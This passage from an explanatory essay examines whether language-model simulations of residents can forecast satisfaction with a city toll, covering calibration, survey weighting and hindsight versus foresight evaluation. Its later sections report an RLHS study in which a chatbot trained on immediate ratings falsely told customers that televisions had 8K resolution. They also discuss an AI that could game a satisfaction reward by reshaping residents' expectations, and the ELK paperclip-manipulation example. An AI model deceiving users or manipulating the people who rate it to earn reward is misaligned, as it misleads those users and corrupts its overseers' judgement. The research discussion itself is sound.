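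Powdthavee's main question was whether the models still put the variation in the right places. Among real people, satisfaction varies most among the poorest. To compare this pattern across sources with different overall spreads, Powdthavee divided each income group's standard deviation by the source's own average:

normalised spread = standard deviation in one income group / average standard deviation across all income groups

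The average gives larger income groups more weight. Suppose two groups of equal size have standard deviations of 3 and 2 among real people but 1.5 and 1 in a model's predictions. The average is 2.5 for the real people and 1.25 for the model. Dividing each standard deviation by its average gives normalised figures of 1.2 and 0.8 in both cases, because the model has halved the spread but kept its pattern across the groups. Here are approximate results for three of the ten income groups.

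| Income group | Real people | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Seventh | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Highest | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In all six models, simulated well-being ratings varied most among the poor. The overall decline in variation with income was statistically indistinguishable from the human one for Claude and DeepSeek, but larger than in the human data for the other four. No model matched the full human pattern exactly.

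A model could produce this pattern because it has learned that poor people's satisfaction varies more, or because of other details in each profile. To separate these explanations, Powdthavee had Claude rate 2,000 people's profiles ten times each, changing only the stated income. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per income step, but the spread did not decline as income rose, and was somewhat larger at both ends of the income range than in the middle. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, the original decline in spread remained almost unchanged. Gemini and DeepSeek also kept most of the decline without the income line.

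The pattern must therefore come largely from the other facts in the profiles. Perhaps poor people differ more in the circumstances that affect satisfaction, so rating them one at a time produces more varied ratings. The analyst then has another reason to copy whole records from a survey, because she would lose much of the pattern if she created poor residents by changing the income line in other residents' personas.

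### When the harm falls on a few

Suppose the toll makes most residents slightly more satisfied but makes a few miserable, such as night workers who have no bus until the second year. The average rating could still rise, and a simulation that understates how much ratings vary would hide the misery of those few.

Suppose life satisfaction among 100,000 people with similar incomes averages 7 and follows a bell curve. With the real standard deviation of 2.17, about 3,250 of them would rate their lives at 3 or lower. With the same average, that number would be about 740 using Gemini's standard deviation of 1.64 and less than one using Claude's 0.90.

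Powdthavee found that the models broadly identified the income groups in which very low satisfaction is most common, but often got its frequency wrong. The council could use such a simulation to decide whom to interview first, but not to decide that too few people suffer to justify an exemption. Normalising doesn't solve this problem, because dividing by the average removes information about the size of the spread.

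Both studies also compare different people at one time, whereas the council wants to know how the same people's lives will change. Unemployed people differ from employed people in more than employment, so a model could predict both groups' satisfaction correctly and still be wrong about how losing a job changes a person's satisfaction. Most tolls would probably change overall life satisfaction by a small fraction of a point. A question about satisfaction with the toll would show larger effects, but neither study tests a question about a particular policy.

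### Does a model see a life as an outsider does?

A model can predict surprisingly well which lives people prefer when they have only read about them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories, each ending with the person's death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life and working conditions, among other things. The choices of two people who read the same pair correlated at 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with people's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

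The model can't have memorised these results, because Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the model before publishing them. Part of its advantage is that it answers more consistently than people, who picked the same story only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. Telling the model about each person's demographics and attitudes made no meaningful difference, so it was mostly predicting what a typical reader would choose. The experiment shows that a model can come close to J, but it provides no E for comparison because nobody had lived these fictional lives.

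*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing insiders, outsiders and models. In the study, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed. Other people and five models then tried to identify the same emotions. Their scores, out of a maximum of 1, combine the share of the writer's emotions they found with the share of their labels that were right. The models scored 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer scored 0.28.

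The models identified the authors' emotions better than other people did, but they still made many errors. They found 50% of the emotions, compared with 29% for demographically similar readers, and 38% of each group's labels were right. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* used reports from 519 people and found that GPT-4 also did well at predicting what people feel while viewing emotional videos and images.

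In these tasks, the model estimates present feelings from the author's words or the video. Predicting how feelings will change is harder. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, successfully used language models to estimate how people felt from what they wrote. But people's recent ratings were more useful for predicting the next change in their feelings, and their texts added little.

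Models can also differ from people in how they expect an outcome to feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel. They described the strength of each model's ratings with a curve of this form:

strength of feeling = b × amount^r

If r is 1, twice the money produces twice the feeling, and if r is close to 0, the amount hardly matters. When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, r was between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, r rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The standard human estimate is about 0.88, though it comes from people's choices, not their ratings.

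With r at 0.2, losing £5 feels only 11% worse than losing £3, but with r at 0.98 it feels 65% worse. If a model treated tolls like these losses, the analyst might tell the council that the price hardly matters after putting the two tolls in separate prompts, but that it matters a great deal after putting them in the same one.

Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people in the same task had rated them about equally. A simulation with that tendency would overrate a policy that gives residents £5 and takes £5 from them. However, Marks and Vollberg gave the models no personas and asked how the models themselves would feel. A model might do better when it predicts a particular person's feelings.

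### Predicted and actual behaviour

In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) compared predictions by models and human outsiders, using records from four studies of apps that help people quit smoking or improve their mental well-being. For example, a model read that a smoker felt confident about preparing to quit but didn't consider it important, and was about to receive feedback from a human coach. It then predicted how much effort the smoker would report putting into the next activity, and how the smoker's confidence and other attitudes would change. Human raters made the same predictions from the same descriptions.

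The best models did about as well as the human raters overall, but in two of the four studies no model matched the raters at predicting how users' circumstances and attitudes would change. Both the models' and the raters' estimates were far from the real records. Between 40 and 200 real observations of each kind of support gave better estimates than any model or the raters. Generating more than about 200 simulated observations did little to improve the estimates. The real observations had an advantage because they came from the same records used to judge the estimates.

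Albers and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the difference between imagining behaviour and carrying it out, not to a weakness specific to language models. The descriptions may also have had too little detail, since some raters remarked afterwards that they needed to know more about the person. The models were fairly small, open ones, so stronger models might do better. Raters and models can also have the same average error while making different mistakes, for example if a rater overestimates a smoker's effort by 2 points and a model underestimates it by 2.

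A model can also agree with people on one judgement and disagree on the decision that seems to follow from it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) presented 12 models with two patients who need the same kidney. One has no harmful habits, and the other has one, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42.

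But in a version where the second patient had since given up the habit, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the first patient. Models that reasoned before answering did so 9.4% of the time, and those that didn't reason did so 24.7% of the time. The models mostly chose at random between the patients. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of a decision based on the habit at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9.

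People in this experiment were also answering questions about a story, with no real kidney at stake. The disagreement is therefore a simulation gap, and it isn't evidence of what doctors or patients do in practice or that the models were wrong about what is fair. For the council, this means a model's answers could match residents' answers about how much drivers are to blame for congestion but still differ on whether drivers should pay.

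### Testing whether models copy forecasting errors

No published study appears to have tested a model against both people's forecasts and the feelings those people later reported. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a model that predicts life under a toll has learned from people who live with tolls or is repeating what people expect of them. A city that is about to introduce a toll could run the test in three steps:

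1. Before the toll starts, ask several hundred residents how satisfied they expect to be with it after a year. Their average is J.
2. At the same time, have the model answer two questions about each resident: what will this person predict now, and what will this person report in a year? Deposit its answers where nobody can change them.
3. After a year, ask the same residents how satisfied they are. Their average is E.

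In the invented figures from earlier, J is 45 and E is 58. The model's two averages might follow any of these patterns.

| What the model does | Predicted forecast | Predicted rating after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Copies residents' forecasts | 45 | 45 |
| Anticipates their mistake | 45 | 58 |
| Predicts only the later rating well | 58 | 58 |
| Predicts neither well | 62 | 70 |

One toll can't settle the matter. A model that has learned from psychology textbooks might add 13 points to every gloomy forecast and be right this time by luck. Researchers would need many events, including some that people forecast accurately and some that turn out worse than people expect. They could then estimate how closely the model's predictions follow each human rating:

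S = a + b × J + c × E

Here S is the model's average prediction of the later rating for one event, and a is a constant. The model copies forecasts if b is close to 1 and c is close to 0, and tracks what people report afterwards if those values are reversed. The estimate is useful only if the gap between J and E varies across events. The number of events matters more than the number of people, as in Mathony and Messerli's comparison.

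Every question must make clear whether it concerns the event or life in general. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the ambiguity that Levine's group identified for a forecasting error. The events must also happen after the model's training ends, because a model could otherwise recall the results of Stockholm's polls instead of predicting them.

Researchers could run a smaller version with existing data, such as the daily forecasts and feelings that Moeck and colleagues collected. They would give a model each person's ratings from the first few days and have it predict both the person's next forecast and how the next day felt. They should also decide in advance which reports count as E. Moeck and colleagues found that people who forecast a better week did feel better from moment to moment, but the forecasts didn't significantly predict how people rated the week afterwards, perhaps because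 fewer people gave that rating.

If a model copies residents' forecasts, the council would do better to poll the residents themselves. If it tracks their later ratings, the council could use it before the toll starts to learn something residents don't yet know.

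## Correcting simulated verdicts with human data

A few hundred human answers can correct the simulation gap for a whole city, because they show how far off the model's answers are on average. Correcting the experience gap requires reports from people who live with the toll or something like it.

### Subtracting the model's average error

Suppose the council asks whether residents approve of the toll. The analyst has a model use the records of 10,000 random residents to simulate their answers, and 62% approve. She then shows the page to another 200 random residents, and 48% approve. When she has the model simulate those same 200 people, it gives 60% approval. The model has overstated approval by 12 points among these 200 people, so she subtracts 12 from 62 and gets a corrected estimate of 50%.

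Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The name dates from 2023, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that survey researchers already knew the calculation as the difference estimator. In symbols,

corrected J = S_all + (J_pairs − S_pairs)

where S_all is the average for the 10,000 simulated residents, J_pairs is the average for the 200 real ones, and S_pairs is the average for their simulated counterparts. Changing the order of the terms makes it clearer what the simulation contributes:

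corrected J = J_pairs + (S_all − S_pairs) = 48 + (62 − 60) = 50

The estimate starts from the real residents' 48% approval. The model adds only 2 points, because it predicts 60% approval among these 200 people and 62% among residents in general. Perhaps the sample happened to include too many suburban drivers. If the model were another 20 points too favourable towards everyone, both predictions would rise by 20 points and the estimate would still be 50%.

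The method therefore works even with an inaccurate model, as long as both groups are random samples of the same population and the model has not learned from the 200 people's answers. Even then, its estimates are right only on average. Hullman and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee an unbiased result from one finite sample, and in their experience researchers often overlook this.

### When the simulation saves interviews

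The corrected estimate would vary from one sample to the next, with a variance of

variance = var(s)/N + var(j − s)/n

j is one person's real answer and s the simulated one, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. N is 10,000 and n is 200. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The first term is tiny because N is large, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

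If the analyst ignored the simulation, the variance would be var(j)/n and the margin 6.9 points. The simulation makes the estimate more precise only if j − s varies less than j, which depends on how often the model predicts individuals' verdicts correctly.

Suppose the simulation is right about 124 of the 200 people. It wrongly predicts approval for 50 and disapproval for 26, which gives the same 12-point error as before. The corrected estimate has a margin of 8.4 points, so the analyst would have had a smaller margin using the human answers alone.

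She can avoid this loss by giving the simulation a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

corrected J = J_pairs + w × (S_all − S_pairs)

variance = w² × var(s)/N + var(j − w × s)/n

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. When N is much larger than n, the best weight is approximately the covariance of j and s divided by the variance of s. This weight is small when the simulated answers barely predict who approves. The table shows the result for three models that all give 62% and 60% but differ in how often they are right about individuals.

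| People the model is right about | Correlation of j and s | Full correction | Best weight | Weighted correction | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.25 | 50.0 ± 8.4 | 0.25 | 48.5 ± 6.7 | 213 |
| 74% | 0.50 | 50.0 ± 6.9 | 0.50 | 49.0 ± 6.0 | 264 |
| 82% | 0.66 | 50.0 ± 5.7 | 0.66 | 49.3 ± 5.2 | 351 |

The last column shows how many people the analyst would need to interview without a simulation to match the precision of the weighted correction. In the first row, simulating 10,000 residents saves her 13 interviews.

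*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives a shortcut for calculating that column, n/(1 − r²), where n is the number of people surveyed and r is the correlation between their answers and the simulated ones. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for their European personas, which would make a survey of 200 people about as precise as a survey of 215 without simulations. Doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation of about 0.7.

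Such correlations are hard to reach with demographic facts, because people who match on those facts still differ. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, gives the example of white American women in their late sixties who weigh 60 to 70 kg and follow no special diet. On the day they described to a national survey, their intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories. Interviews would help, as they did for Park and colleagues, but the analyst would have to interview the 10,000 residents as well as the 200, and could then ask them all about the toll directly instead of simulating their answers.

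Estimating the weight from the same few people also adds error. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for data that follow a bell curve, the weighted correction improves on the human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 people and 0.07 for 200. Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the margin also tends to make the margin too small. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the sample in half, using the weight estimated from each half to correct the other, and averaging the two results.

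### Savings in real surveys

In tests on real surveys, simulated answers have only slightly reduced the number of human answers needed. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) simulated answers to three American survey questions, about food, living standards and the Supreme Court. Depending on the method, the uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value. Correcting them with 100 human answers and the best weight reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

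That improvement is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems. The best weights for the simulation averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the corrected figures were close to the plain average of the 100 people. Adding the simulation with these weights made the estimates about as accurate as surveying 101 to 114 people without it. The full correction was equivalent to surveying fewer than 100 people in every case, typically about 60 to 70. All four models were small or cheap, and a better model might justify a higher weight.

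Larger tests gave similar results. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two American surveys, using census records as the large file. The best language model increased the effective sample by less than 3%, while statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased it by 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, combined with 100,000 simulated ones, were worth at most 11,275 human decisions.

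Unlike a statistical model, a language model can predict people's answers without being trained on earlier ones. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. A council introducing a new toll has no such answers, so a language model may be the best predictor available.

Simulation can save more when a survey has many questions, because respondents can be shifted between them. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight for the simulated answers was zero on 66 of 201 questions. Weighted correction alone reduced the squared error by 3.6% in one survey and 1.5% in the other. The reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5% when they also moved respondents from questions the model predicted well to questions it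 predicted badly. Their rule assigns twice as many people to one question as to another if the correction leaves four times as much variance on the first. They used earlier surveys with both human and simulated answers to predict which questions would be hard to correct.

### Fine-tuning on a small pilot

The analyst could instead use her human answers to train the model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Mean*, using a Korean survey of 1,466 people who rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned a small model on 74 of these people and had it predict the answers of the other 1,392. For each person, they compared the predicted gap between ratings of true and false claims with the real gap.

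| Method | Correlation with the real person | Distance from the real distribution (0 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, one claim at a time | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned, model writes its answer as text | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned, model picks from fixed categories | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The two fine-tuned versions learned from the same 74 people and differed only in how they produced an answer, but one was the best method in the table and the other was the worst. Choi and colleagues ran each version once, with one draw of 74 people, so another draw might change the order. Even the best version did poorly on conservatives. Its agreement with the real links between people's characteristics and their judgement was 0.85 overall but 0.40 for conservatives, though the 0.40 is very uncertain because there were only 215 of them.

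Fine-tuning and correction need data from different people. Choi and colleagues tried to correct the text-writing version with the same 74 people it had trained on, and its average rating for false claims only moved from 1.57 to 1.58, while the real average was 2.04. The model had largely memorised those people's answers, so comparing its answers with theirs revealed almost no error.

Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. In a separate test, they applied one overall correction to everyone. The error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. If the council wants a figure for night workers, the analyst needs a random sample of night workers to correct it.

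### Why a similarity check is not enough

Many researchers check that a model's answers resemble people's in one study, then use the model alone in the next without correcting its answers. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation, and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about people, however close the resemblance was.

Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who set out the conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones. The model must not have seen the test questions in training, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is estimating. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model got 90% of answers right, but a regression on those answers was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The same could happen with the toll if most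 of the model's few errors concerned night workers. An analyst could rule this out only by collecting the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

No theory comparable to the physics of thermometers explains why a model that is right about parking charges should be right about tolls. People can reasonably trust a thermometer at temperatures where nobody has checked it, because physicists know why one that is accurate at 20 degrees should be accurate at 25.

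Statistical calibration, which includes prediction-powered inference, replaces this guess with assumptions that the analyst can largely control, such as random sampling. Hullman and colleagues admit that calibration may not be worth the effort, because a human sample large enough to measure the model's error may already answer the question. They accept uncorrected simulations for exploring ideas that people will later test. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) accepts them for guessing the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing a human sample.

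Calibration moves the estimate towards the quantity measured in the human sample. The 200 residents read a page about the policy, so the result is an estimate of J. To estimate E with the same formula, the analyst would need 200 people who have lived with the policy instead.

### Asking someone who has been there

The simplest way to reduce the experience gap is to use reports from people who have had the experience instead of anyone's forecast. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* with female students about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some predicted how much they would enjoy it from the man's photo and profile, and others predicted it knowing only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, using the other woman's report halved the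 prediction error, but 75% of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a personality test put them in an unflattering category. Those who knew only how another student had felt made errors 63% smaller than those who had read descriptions of the categories.

A report from experience can also include things a description leaves out. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, describe a study in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Other people who knew what the prize was didn't accurately predict how they would feel after both, apparently because they forgot about the task, but those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt did. Likewise, when drivers in a city with a toll report how satisfied they are, their answers can already reflect the confusing app and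 the quieter street.

Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) notes that other people's reports are a poor guide where emotional responses vary widely, though Gilbert thinks such cases are rare. Everyone on those dates had a similar experience, five minutes with one of the same few men, but a toll costs a night nurse £700 a year and a cyclist nothing. For the toll, the analyst should look for reports from night workers who drive, and show their spread as well as their average.

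She also shouldn't expect residents to correct their own forecasts after reading the reports. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people to imagine a year with kidney disease. People told only that ten patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average predicted that they would be less happy than that. People who also read about dialysis predicted even less happiness, and people who read only about dialysis predicted the least. Nobody in the study later got the disease, so the patients' average is only an estimate of how they would have felt. Still, people gave the patients' experience less weight when they also had a description of dialysis. A faithful simulation of residents would do the same, so the analyst should report J alongside what drivers elsewhere say, rather than add their reports to the page and ask again.

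### Borrowing the change from another city

If another city surveyed its residents before and after introducing a toll, the analyst can apply the change there to her own estimate:

estimated E = corrected J + (E_other − J_other)

The result depends heavily on which city is used for comparison. Approval rose by 19 points in Stockholm's first months and not at all in Bergen in 2016, so a corrected 50% could become 69% or stay at 50%. Surveying more people in either city would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from having so few cities. The result is therefore best reported as a range, with the reasons why this toll might resemble one case more than the other.

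Other things may also have changed while the toll was new. Suppose that over one year, satisfaction with travel rises by 6 points in a city with a toll and by 4 points in a similar city without one. If satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the toll, the toll accounts for only 2 of the 6 points. Without the second city for comparison, the analyst might attribute to the toll a rise that cheaper fuel caused.

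Comparisons fail when the policies have little in common besides a name, or when the question changed between surveys, as it did in New York. They can also mislead if cities drop unpopular tolls before the later survey. The remaining cities would then make it look as if people grow to accept every toll.

### Trying it and switching it off

A reversible trial measures E for the policy and city in question. The council could ask 500 residents the same questions before the toll starts and again after one, three and six months. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average change would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Some residents could also answer short questions on their phones at random times, to measure how they feel during the day as well as how they judge the toll.

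Simulation can help here too. Before the trial, the analyst has the model predict how each resident will rate the toll after six months. She then uses the surveyed residents' ratings to correct the citywide prediction. The formula now estimates E because these ratings come from people who have lived with the toll.

The council could also refund the toll to a random half of the drivers who volunteer. Comparing the two halves would show how paying the toll affects drivers' satisfaction. It wouldn't measure the benefits of less traffic, because both groups get them.

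A trial still differs from the permanent policy. People who know that the toll ends in June may put up with it without moving house or selling a car. A six-month trial may be long enough for annoyance to fade but end before the night bus starts in the second year. Some measures, such as demolishing a neighbourhood for a ring road, can't be trialled because nobody can undo them, and others, such as a pension reform, take too long to trial.

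None of these remedies works for an outcome with no precedent. No one has lived with it, so there are no reports to use, no change to borrow and nothing to correct the model with. The analyst can look for reports on its parts, for example from people who had to retire later than planned and from people who lost a tenth of their income. But those reports don't show how the two changes feel together, or how they feel when everyone in a society faces them. The council may still have a well-corrected estimate of what residents expect, and should label it that way. Calling it a forecast of their satisfaction would assume, without data, that the experience gap is zero.

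### A procedure for the toll

1. Decide whether the council needs J or E, for which groups, and how large an error it can accept.
2. Work out what people alone would cost. A margin of 5 points on a yes-or-no question takes about 385 random residents, and a simulation like the one in the first row of the weighting table would reduce that to about 360. If the council can afford 385, it should survey them and skip the simulation.
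3. Otherwise, divide the human sample at random before anyone sees the answers. Of 500 people, the analyst might use 100 to choose a prompt or fine-tune the model, 300 for the correction and 100 for a final check. The last 100 can't confirm the result closely, but they would expose a serious mistake such as a reversed scale. These numbers are only an illustration; *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for how much human data is enough.
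4. Fix the model version, prompt and page, then simulate the people in the sample and the large file in the same way.
5. Report the corrected estimate next to the estimate from people alone, each with its margin. Correct every group that matters with its own people.
6. If the council needs E, collect reports from people who live with a similar toll, or run a trial. Show the result separately from J.
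7. Repeat the human sample whenever the model, the prompt, the page or the population changes. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that researchers must establish validity for each specific procedure and use, and can't infer it from how capable a model is in general. Public opinion can change too, as it did in Stockholm before the trial.
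8. Stop simulating when the variance of the corrected estimate is no smaller than that of people alone, which is the rule Krsteski and colleagues suggest. Stop as well when a group is too small to correct separately, or when the margin includes both answers to the council's question. In each case, the next step is to ask more people.

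## Choosing between futures by the judges' scores

So far, the council has had a plan in mind and the simulated residents have only rated it. An analyst can also use the ratings to choose a plan. She might have a model draft 100 versions of the toll, then recommend the one that scores highest, or she might train an AI on the ratings until it writes plans that score well. Judging errors do more damage here than in a report, because plans the judges overrate are more likely to be selected, and a trained AI learns to write such plans.

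In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), language-model agents voted on transport policies in simulated citywide referendums. GPT-4o's agents favoured one policy in Chicago and another in Houston, and the voting method made little difference. Their priorities broadly resembled those of a conventional optimisation model. The paper leaves to future research whether actual residents would vote the same way.

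### Judging a future from inside or from outside

In hindsight evaluation, people who live in an outcome judge it after it has happened, while in foresight evaluation an outsider judges a predicted outcome beforehand. If the council only wants a forecast, the obvious people to ask are those who have paid the toll for a year. But suppose it trains an AI to design the toll and its publicity, and rewards the AI for residents' satisfaction a year later. It may be easier for the AI to raise satisfaction by lowering what residents expect of their journeys than by shortening them.

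*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, gives an extreme example. A man watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has picked to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can look back over his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If we judge the advertisement by his later opinion, it did him a lot of good.

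If the man judges his possible futures before watching the advertisement, he can reach a different verdict without knowing how it works. He could watch any of many advertisements, and beforehand he wouldn't much care which. In nearly all of those futures he would think a life spent on paperclips was a waste, and he would disagree only if he had seen the one the marketer chose. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over futures that look equally good beforehand, because such manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Drivers who simply get used to a toll would do so whichever posters the city put up, so averaging wouldn't discount their change of mind.

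The outside judge can also go wrong, because she may not understand what she sees. Someone from 1926 who saw a family today spend an evening in one room, each looking at a separate screen, could hardly say whether it was a good evening. She might judge by whether they seemed content, but then she would be relying on the judgment of the people inside that future, which manipulation may have shaped. A badly written description creates the same problem. If the page about the toll consisted mostly of predicted testimonials from satisfied drivers, today's residents would have little else to judge.

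### A chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues try to get round this by having each person judge only a small step into the future. Their proposal presupposes an AI that predicts the results of its actions and honestly answers factual questions about them, such as whether a camera shows what is really happening. How to build one is an open problem, and the main subject of their report. With such an AI, the procedure for the nurse would run like this:

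1. The AI predicts what would follow from each action it could take. Each predicted future contains a version of the nurse who is one day older.
2. The nurse asks about these versions and picks the one she would most like to decide on her behalf. She only has to check ordinary things, such as whether that person is safe and has eaten. She can also pick someone else whose judgement she trusts more.
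3. That delegate chooses a delegate from the same range of futures. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts her choice.
4. The AI repeats this many times. The delegates gradually learn more, until they can judge matters that today's nurse couldn't.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

The delegates compare possible futures, including ones they don't live in, so an AI can't raise a future's rating just by making the people in it easy to please.

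The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans. It also assumes that people will accept a long period in which AI systems protect them and gather resources but mostly wait for them to work out what they want, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. Christiano and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration and don't claim that it is precise, or even necessarily desirable.

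Small mistakes could add up along the chain. If each handover had a 1% chance of going wrong, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 40 went wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today shape the person who will choose tomorrow. That is a fair answer to the worry that people will choose badly, but the simulated person who chooses tomorrow is only a prediction and may hold opinions that no real person would have come to.

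They don't expect an AI to predict the views of distant people in any detail. It would only have to keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf and let them use that influence once they know what they want. This makes the scheme more believable, but less useful to a council that has to choose between two tolls this year.

Averaging over futures can also mislead. Suppose that most changes to the composition of the air would drive people mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. Most of the futures in the average would then contain mad people, so the average would mostly reflect their conclusions. Christiano and colleagues would give more weight to futures that resemble the conditions humans are adapted to. This requires an AI that can recognise which conditions matter.

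### Ratings given before the consequences

An experiment with shopping advice seems to support the opposite position, that judges should see the consequences before scoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, people mostly rate a conversation as soon as it ends, when they can only guess whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows people a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

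In the main test, a customer asks a chatbot about three products, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features but has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. In training, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. It judged immediately after deciding what to buy for one set of chatbots, and only once it had the simulated outcome of the purchase for the other. Training took 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice.

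Training a chatbot on immediate judgements made the simulated customers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but this chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

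| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference.

The participants were playing a role, though, with a requirement the researchers had given them, and none of them took a television home. "Hindsight" here meant reading one more fact. In the terms used for the toll, the second rating is still J, based on a more accurate description. The experiment shows how much harm false or missing facts can do, but not whether simulated hindsight corrects people's mistaken forecasts of their own feelings.

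Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate. As long as the simulation has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't improve an outcome by describing it falsely. That removes the reward for lying, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. If the simulation overrates one brand of television, training will reward a chatbot for steering people towards that brand, which it could do with truthful advice.

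### Where the two positions conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what "before" means. The raters in the hindsight experiment judged a simulated outcome they hadn't lived through, so by Christiano and colleagues' standard they were outside judges. Christiano and colleagues also want the judge to be informed, so theirs can question an honest AI about what is going to happen.

Liang and colleagues worry that an adviser will give the judge a false picture of the outcome, and they assume in their mathematics that the user's preferences stay fixed. A shopper who needs 8K resolution still needs it after buying the wrong television, so he can tell that the chatbot misled him. Christiano and colleagues worry instead that the outcome will change those preferences. More hindsight wouldn't help the man with the paperclips, because he would only become surer that the advertisement was good for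 him.

Hindsight and foresight evaluation still conflict when an outcome changes people for the better in ways they couldn't have appreciated beforehand. If a resident comes to value quiet streets, hindsight evaluation counts her new standard, but foresight evaluation counts it only if her earlier self would have trusted her later self to judge.

The council can guard against both dangers by having someone other than the toll's designer predict its consequences, then asking today's residents to judge them. It can still measure residents' satisfaction after a year to learn how the toll turned out. Paying or training the designer based on that measurement is riskier, because the designer can then gain by changing the residents instead of the traffic.

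### The winner's score is too high

Suppose nobody is manipulating anyone and the judge's errors are random, as likely to be too high as too low. The analyst has 100 versions of the toll. Their true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, and so do the judge's errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.07. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about 17.7 points above the average version.

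It won't really be that much better. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences and half from errors, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real:

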